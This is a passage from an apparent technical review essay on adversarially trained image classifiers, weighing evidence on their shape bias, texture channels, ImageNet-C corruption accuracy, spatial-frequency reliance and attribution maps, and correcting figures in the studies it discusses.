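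Robust networks also don't always have fewer features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features while improving robustness. In its experiments on small image datasets, the number rose when the task was easy for the size of the network and fell when it was hard. ImageNet is presumably a hard case, so the paper's account probably predicts a fall there too. But if robustness can come with more features on easier tasks, it can't consist of having fewer features.

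### Why shape-biased networks have more texture detectors

The networks that rely more on shape also have more texture detectors, which seems odd but is partly explained by NetDissect's labels. Its textures include "striped", "banded" and "spiralled", and the robust AlexNet has many more channels for the first two. A channel that responds to stripes also responds to the lines and edges that make up outlines.

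Chen and colleagues tested this by setting one channel at a time to zero and running the cue-conflict images again. A channel's Shape score is the number of images that the network had assigned to the shape class and that get a different answer without the channel. Its Texture score is the same count for images originally assigned to the texture class. They give three examples:

| Channel | NetDissect label | IoU | Shape score | Texture score |
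| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard AlexNet, layer 4 | Spiralled | 0.0568 | 18 | 22 |
| Robust AlexNet, layer 5 | Banded | 0.0409 | 17 | 19 |
| Standard AlexNet, layer 5 | Cobwebbed | 0.0542 | 3 | 17 |

The "spiralled" channel responds to round things such as wheels and clocks. It helps the network recognise clocks and cars by shape, but also reddish-pink cars, birds and chairs by texture. The "banded" channel helps it recognise knives and bottles by both shape and texture. The "cobwebbed" channel mostly helps it recognise animals by their fur.

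On average, texture channels in the standard AlexNet have a Texture score almost twice their Shape score, while in the robust AlexNet the two scores are about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust channels are "generalists", low-level feature detectors that favour neither cue. They also suggest that NetDissect needs new labels and additional patterns, such as single lines and silhouettes.

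The scores are raw counts, however, and the two networks start with very different numbers of shape and texture answers. The standard AlexNet gives 2.8 texture answers for every shape answer. If removing a channel changed answers at random, the channel's Texture score would be 2.8 times its Shape score, so a ratio of almost two means that shape answers were more likely to change than texture answers. The robust AlexNet gives 1.9 shape answers for every texture answer, so equal scores mean that a texture answer was about 1.9 times as likely to change as a shape answer.

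The same correction alters the interpretation of two of the three examples. Without the "spiralled" channel, a shape answer is 2.3 times as likely to change as a texture answer. Without the "banded" channel, which looks balanced in the table, a texture answer is 2.1 times as likely to change as a shape answer. The original interpretation of "cobwebbed" still holds, as texture answers are twice as likely to change as shape answers without that channel.

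The experiment supports the claim that a channel with a texture label can help a network recognise shapes, which is enough to resolve the puzzle. It doesn't show that robust channels are neutral between shape and texture. If anything, the texture channels of the robust AlexNet matter more for its texture answers than for its shape answers, as expected from their label.

### Different meanings of simplicity

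"Simplicity bias" more often means something else in machine learning, and the two meanings can conflict. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use it for a network's tendency to rely on whichever feature separates the classes most simply. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. For example, colour is a simple feature for separating white swans from bears and fails only on polar bears, while shape is a complex feature that works almost every time.

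In one experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. The networks used only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not change their answers. Yet a GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Ignoring the photographs, the more complex feature, also made the networks fragile, because an attacker had to alter only the digit. If a network used many features, the attacker would have to change many of them at once. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined this kind of bias toward simple features for networks with one hidden layer.

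In this sense, a network that moves from texture or colour to shape becomes less biased towards simplicity. Chen and colleagues call the same network more biased towards simplicity because they look at individual filters and channels rather than the boundary between classes. The two descriptions are compatible, since a network can combine many simple edge detectors into a complex judgement about shape. But Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training did not remove the bias on their artificial datasets. The networks combined several simple features and still ignored the complex ones, so adversarial training doesn't always move a network towards more complex features.

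Chen and colleagues also say that robust networks represent simpler functions, but simple parts don't establish that, as an experiment on a language model illustrates. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, one of them adversarially, and studied how they identify which of two people a sentence refers to. The robust copy used 26% fewer features on this task, but it needed about 1,000 internal connections to reproduce 70% of the behaviour, against 512 for the ordinary copy. At 85% both needed about 1,000, and at 95% the robust copy needed 2,000 against 16,000. Which copy has the simpler mechanism therefore depends on how much of the behaviour the mechanism must reproduce. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the image classifiers.

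## What the biases imply for robustness

Geirhos and colleagues claimed that a shape bias makes a network more robust to distortions it never trained on. Adversarial training produces a strong shape bias in a different way, so it provides a second test of the claim. If the claim holds in general, networks trained to resist attacks should also handle noise, blur and bad weather better.

### Results on damaged photographs

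ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs that software has damaged in 15 common ways, such as adding noise, blur or fog. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen used it on photographs that both networks in a pair label correctly when undamaged. The 2021 and 2022 versions of their study give different mean accuracies:

| Network | 2021, printed mean (%) | 2022, printed mean (%) | 2022, average of the 15 rows (%) |
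| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, standard | 35.06 | 37.16 | 35.30 |
| AlexNet, robust | 44.94 | 47.34 | 44.87 |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 58.27 | 59.38 | 58.14 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 38.76 | 40.34 | 38.61 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 56.92 | 51.70 | 49.75 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp PGD1 | – | 57.86 | 55.63 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp PGD5 | – | 62.80 | 60.84 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 48.80 | 51.72 | 48.94 |

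The printed 2022 means are 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the averages of the 15 corruptions they are meant to summarise. Including the table's four extra corruptions doesn't reproduce the printed means either. Two of the extra rows, Gaussian blur and spatter, are identical to the second decimal, so at least one of them is probably a copying error. On the row averages, the standard ResNet-50 is slightly ahead of the robust one rather than tied with it.

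The near-tie is also new in the 2022 version, where the standard ResNet-50 scored 4 to 9 points lower than in 2021 on all 15 corruptions while the robust network's scores hardly changed. The exception is the robust network's 2021 score for Gaussian noise, 33.57%, which doesn't fit the printed mean and is probably a misprint for about 44.6%. Chen and colleagues don't explain the standard network's drop, and its accuracy on clean photographs is the same in both versions.

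The drop matters for the last version's claim that the robust ResNet-50 consistently does better on noise. In 2021, the standard network was ahead on impulse noise, by 45.45% to 41.18%.

Adversarial training helped AlexNet, hurt GoogLeNet badly and hurt ResNet-50 by somewhere between one and eight points, although it raised the shape bias of all three by about 40 points or more. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even an improvement on ImageNet-C could not be attributed to shape bias, because the corruptions change both shape and texture. For the same reason, the losses cannot be attributed to shape bias either.

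PGD5, one of the two AdvProp networks, does best on ImageNet-C. It beats the standard ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions and the robust one on 11. PGD5 is still texture-biased, so a network doesn't need to prefer shape to do well on this benchmark. But it is more shape-biased than the standard network, so its results aren't evidence that texture bias improves robustness.

The averages also hide very large differences between corruptions. These are some of the 2022 results, with the standard network first and the robust one second:

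| Corruption | AlexNet (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glass blur | 22.76 → 44.50 | 22.62 → 43.17 | 20.71 → 51.53 |
| Pixelation | 57.94 → 79.46 | 82.47 → 79.35 | 62.40 → 83.21 |
| Gaussian noise | 11.05 → 56.10 | 56.34 → 26.78 | 38.43 → 45.03 |
| Defocus blur | 24.34 → 28.15 | 39.63 → 26.52 | 43.77 → 37.95 |
| Frost | 21.46 → 13.85 | 46.14 → 8.38 | 37.72 → 33.51 |
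| Fog | 27.86 → 1.64 | 64.37 → 12.30 | 56.78 → 3.81 |
| Contrast | 18.24 → 2.06 | 78.38 → 22.63 | 53.67 → 3.46 |

The robust ResNet-50 is two and a half times as accurate as the standard one on images with glass blur, but it classifies very few images correctly in fog or at low contrast. These corruptions affect the other two designs the same way.

### The frequency explanation

The usual explanation for this pattern involves spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Fur and film grain are high-frequency, while the broad form of an animal against the sky is mostly low-frequency. Chen and colleagues cite *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin and colleagues (2019), for the point that robust networks can do better on images with high-frequency noise. Gavrikov and colleagues developed an explanation of this kind in their 2023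 study:

1. Ordinary networks rely on fine detail, so an attack can change their answers by altering that detail slightly.
2. Adversarial training makes fine detail an unreliable clue, and the network learns to rely on broad form instead.
3. Textures consist largely of fine detail, and shapes need low frequencies, so the network also moves from texture to shape.

Such a network should tolerate damage to fine detail but lose accuracy when the low frequencies change, which fits much of the table. Pixelation destroys fine detail, and glass blur scrambles pixels over short distances. Fog changes the low frequencies by adding a smooth haze over large areas. Lowering the contrast also changes them, because it shrinks all differences in brightness, and most of those in a photograph are between broad areas of light and dark.

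The robust GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 both do worse than their standard counterparts on images with defocus blur. This is harder to explain, because blur removes fine detail and leaves the broad form, which should favor robust networks. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on images stripped of high frequencies only from 38.98% to 40.31%. One possible explanation is that robust networks cope better with false detail than with missing detail.

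The results conflict on noise, which should be the easiest case. The robust GoogLeNet is less than half as accurate as the standard one on Gaussian noise. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on images with uniform noise from 37.97% to 26.09%. They tested different images from Chen and colleagues and didn't restrict the comparison to photographs that both networks label correctly, which may explain part of the disagreement.

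Gavrikov and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training may make a network less accurate on images without a natural mix of frequencies. Adversarial changes are too faint to alter an image's overall mix much, so the network gets more training on images with a natural mix. With adversarial training, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83.62% to 32.12% on images with altered contrast, but rose from 49.12% to 66.12% on a set of locally warped images with a nearly natural mix.

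This would explain the loss on uniform noise, but it has exceptions too. Images in false colours keep a nearly natural mix, yet accuracy on them fell from 95.62% to 90.71%.

### Do robust networks use the right frequencies?

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured which spatial frequencies people and networks need to recognize images. In their test, 14 people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories, with noise added to one narrow band of frequencies at a time. If a little noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer depends on that band. The range of frequencies an observer depends on is its channel.

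The human channel spans one octave, or a doubling of frequency, from about 28 to 56 cycles across the image. The networks' channels span two to four octaves, and four octaves is a sixteenfold range. Subramanian and colleagues report that adversarial training increases robustness but widens the channel even further. The simplest version of the frequency account, in which a network gives up high frequencies in exchange for low ones, doesn't easily explain this result, because such an exchange would move the channel but needn't widen it.

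The width, centre and peak sensitivity of the channel together explain 66% of the variance in robustness among adversarially trained networks, and 51% of the variance in shape bias. These are correlations, and the link between width and robustness is the opposite of what a comparison with people would suggest.

The widening may also come partly from the test. Subramanian and colleagues measured how much noise lowers accuracy to 50%, using photographs reduced to a fifth of their normal contrast. Robust networks do badly at low contrast even without noise, so they start closer to 50%, and a little noise in almost any band can push them below it.

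Gavrikov repeated the test with far more photographs in the 2024 comparison of 48 networks, correcting for each network's accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. The results don't settle the question. In one passage, the adversarially trained networks are among those with the narrowest channels, but in another, adversarial robustness is associated with a wider channel. The centre of the channel had no significant correlation with any kind of robustness.

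Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, changed the frequencies that networks rely on and then measured robustness. They started from networks that learn to match activity in the human visual system while they learn to classify images. Matching later visual areas makes these networks harder to attack. To find out which frequencies each network relied on, they measured where successful attacks concentrated their changes.

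The more robust networks relied more on the human channel (a rank correlation of 0.98) and on very low frequencies (0.87), and less on the octave just above the human channel (−0.81). Training experiments gave a frequency explanation weaker support than these correlations did. When Shao and colleagues trained other networks to favour the human channel, by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images, robustness didn't improve and sometimes fell. Training networks to favour low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it shifted their reliance much further than matching brain activity had.

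Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like representations. They studied brain-matched networks, so adversarial training could work differently. Even so, their result makes it less likely that a shift to low frequencies alone makes the networks that Chen and colleagues trained robust. The shift explains which corruptions hurt robust networks better than it explains why those networks withstand attacks.

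### Is shape bias a cause of robustness?

Gavrikov's comparison also tested shape bias. All 48 networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without extra data, so differences in architecture can't explain the results. Their training methods differ, and include adversarial training, training on repainted images and training on photographs altered in other ways. The comparison tested the networks on ordinary photographs, damaged photographs, drawings and other renditions, and adversarial attacks.

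Shape bias did not predict performance across these tests. The clearest pattern was that more shape-biased networks did worse on ordinary photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, performance first rose with shape bias and then fell. The networks that did best under attack, and on drawings and renditions, followed shape and texture about equally often. The robust ResNet-50 of Chen and colleagues has a shape bias of 70%, which is past the level at which performance peaked.

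Gavrikov neither establishes nor rules out that the balance between shape and texture itself affects robustness. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison used the same training settings except for attack strength, and a stronger attack changes much besides raising shape bias. However, an earlier training method raised shape bias without improving accuracy on common corruptions, so greater shape bias does not always improve robustness.

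In 2024 Qiu, Kan and colleagues, in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained a shape-biased and a texture-biased ResNet-50 on 64 animal and 64 artefact classes from ImageNet. They replaced about half the training images with edge drawings or similar contour maps for the shape-biased network, and with shuffled patches for the texture-biased one. The shape-biased network averaged 45.6% on the 15 corruptions and the texture-biased one 41.3%, but the texture-biased network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the image.

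This experiment helps test whether shape bias explains the results of Chen and colleagues. If it does, another shape-biased ResNet-50 should have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of the robust ResNet-50. On 9 of the 15 corruptions, however, the more shape-biased network does better in one study and worse in the other (using the 2022 figures). In fog, the shape-biased network of Qiu and colleagues leads by 11 points, while the robust ResNet-50 trails by 53. On glass blur, the robust network leads by 31 points, while Qiu and colleagues' network trails by nearly three.

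The two studies used different classes and training images, so the small differences mean little. But the difference in fog is far too large to dismiss. Shape bias is very unlikely to be the reason robust networks fail in fog or do so well on glass blur.

A general preference for shape is also more useful for recognising artefacts, such as chairs, than for telling apart animals, such as zebras and horses. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on shape alone or texture alone, using all 128 classes. On damaged images of artefacts, the networks trained on shape reached 33% accuracy and those trained on texture 20%. For animals, the networks trained on texture did slightly better, at 26% against 24%.

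Qiu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Mummadi and colleagues, who attributed the robustness of networks trained on repainted images to the repainting and not to the shape bias it produces. That would explain why Geirhos and colleagues saw shape bias and robustness rise together, since the repainting could cause both without either causing the other.

### The authors' wider explanations and proposals

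Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings explain why robust networks benefit from being larger and why they are useful for synthesising images. They argue that each robust neuron responds to fewer kinds of input, so a network needs more of them to do the same work. They did not vary the size of their networks to test this.

The results of Gavrikov and colleagues support the observation that larger networks lose less accuracy. Adversarial training with an L2 limit of 3 lowers accuracy on clean photographs by 16.7 points for ResNet-18, 13.0 points for ResNet-50 and 10.1 points for an even larger, wider ResNet. But the narrower range of inputs per channel is only one of many possible reasons why larger networks might lose less.

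The evidence is even weaker for image synthesis, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the probability a classifier gives to a chosen class. Robust networks work well for this, and Chen and colleagues argue in the body of the paper that smoother filters and simpler preferred inputs are "consistent with" the networks' success at synthesis. This claim is more modest than the one in the abstract, and fairer, because they didn't synthesise images with networks that have one property and not the other.

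Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen also suggest that robust networks transfer better to new tasks because their channels are generalists. This explanation depends on the Shape and Texture scores, which do not show that robust channels are neutral between shape and texture.

Their most concrete proposal is to combine a standard network, which would contribute texture, with a robust one, which would contribute shape. A system that always chose the better of the two ResNet-50s for each corruption in their 2022 table would average 57.0%, compared with 49.8% and 48.9% for the networks separately. That is a substantial gain, but PGD5, a single network, reaches 60.8%. A system that chose separately for each image might do better, but it would first have to learn which network to trust.

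Qiu and colleagues later built a similar system, with shared early layers and three final parts, one trained to favour shape, one texture and one neither. A fourth part sets the weight of each for a given image. The system averaged 57.2% across tests of corruption, attacks, changes of style and a new set of photographs, against 42.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A control with three identical final parts scored 55.7%, so specialising in shape and texture accounts for only 1.5 points of the gain. None of the parts came from adversarial training, so this does not directly test the original proposal.

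Chen and colleagues also proposed penalties that encourage smooth filters or gradients. Wang and colleagues had already smoothed the filters of a trained network, which made it slightly more robust but much less accurate on clean images. The experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that pushing networks towards low frequencies during training would modestly improve their robustness to attacks.

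Among the 48 networks that Gavrikov compared, a preference for low frequencies predicted only resistance to attacks, and networks with some ability to use high frequencies tended to do better on everything else. This is evidence against Chen and colleagues' hope that smoothness might also improve generalisation.

### Are robust networks easier to explain?

Nguyen and Chen also contributed to a follow-up, *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022). It studied attribution maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Robust networks have smoother gradients, so their maps might be cleaner and more accurate.

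The study covered 12 networks: standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2, plus the two AdvProp ResNet-50s. Nourelahi and colleagues used nine methods to make maps for 2,000 photographs that both networks in a pair label correctly, then repeated the tests on 2,000 random photographs. They left out photographs in which the object fills more than half the image, since almost any map would locate it.

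Two of their four measures test whether a map locates the object. One checks whether the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object, and the other checks whether a box derived from the map overlaps that box enough. Robust networks did significantly better on both, but only with the three methods that use gradients with respect to the pixels. There was no significant difference with the other six, which either combine the channels of a late layer or alter parts of the image and observe the effect.

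The advantage has limited practical value because someone who wants a good map can use GradCAM, a fast method that uses a late layer, on either kind of network. Averaged over ten networks, GradCAM passed the box-overlap test for 62% of the images, while the three gradient methods passed it for 43% to 47%.

The other two measures track the network's confidence as the most important pixels disappear from the image or return to it. Robust networks always did better on the deletion measure and standard ones on the insertion measure. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to the networks' different confidence levels, so neither measure is a fair way to compare the two kinds of network. The standard ResNet-50 gives its answers an average probability of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56, and a network's average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its deletion score.

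No network was best on all three of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and map quality. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend PGD1 as the best compromise, because it combines high accuracy on ordinary photographs with strong results on both object-finding measures and the insertion measure. The insertion result should count for little, though, because that measure depends heavily on confidence. The follow-up also describes the 1 and 5 in PGD1 and PGD5 as numbers of attack steps, whereas the original study describes them as L2 limits.
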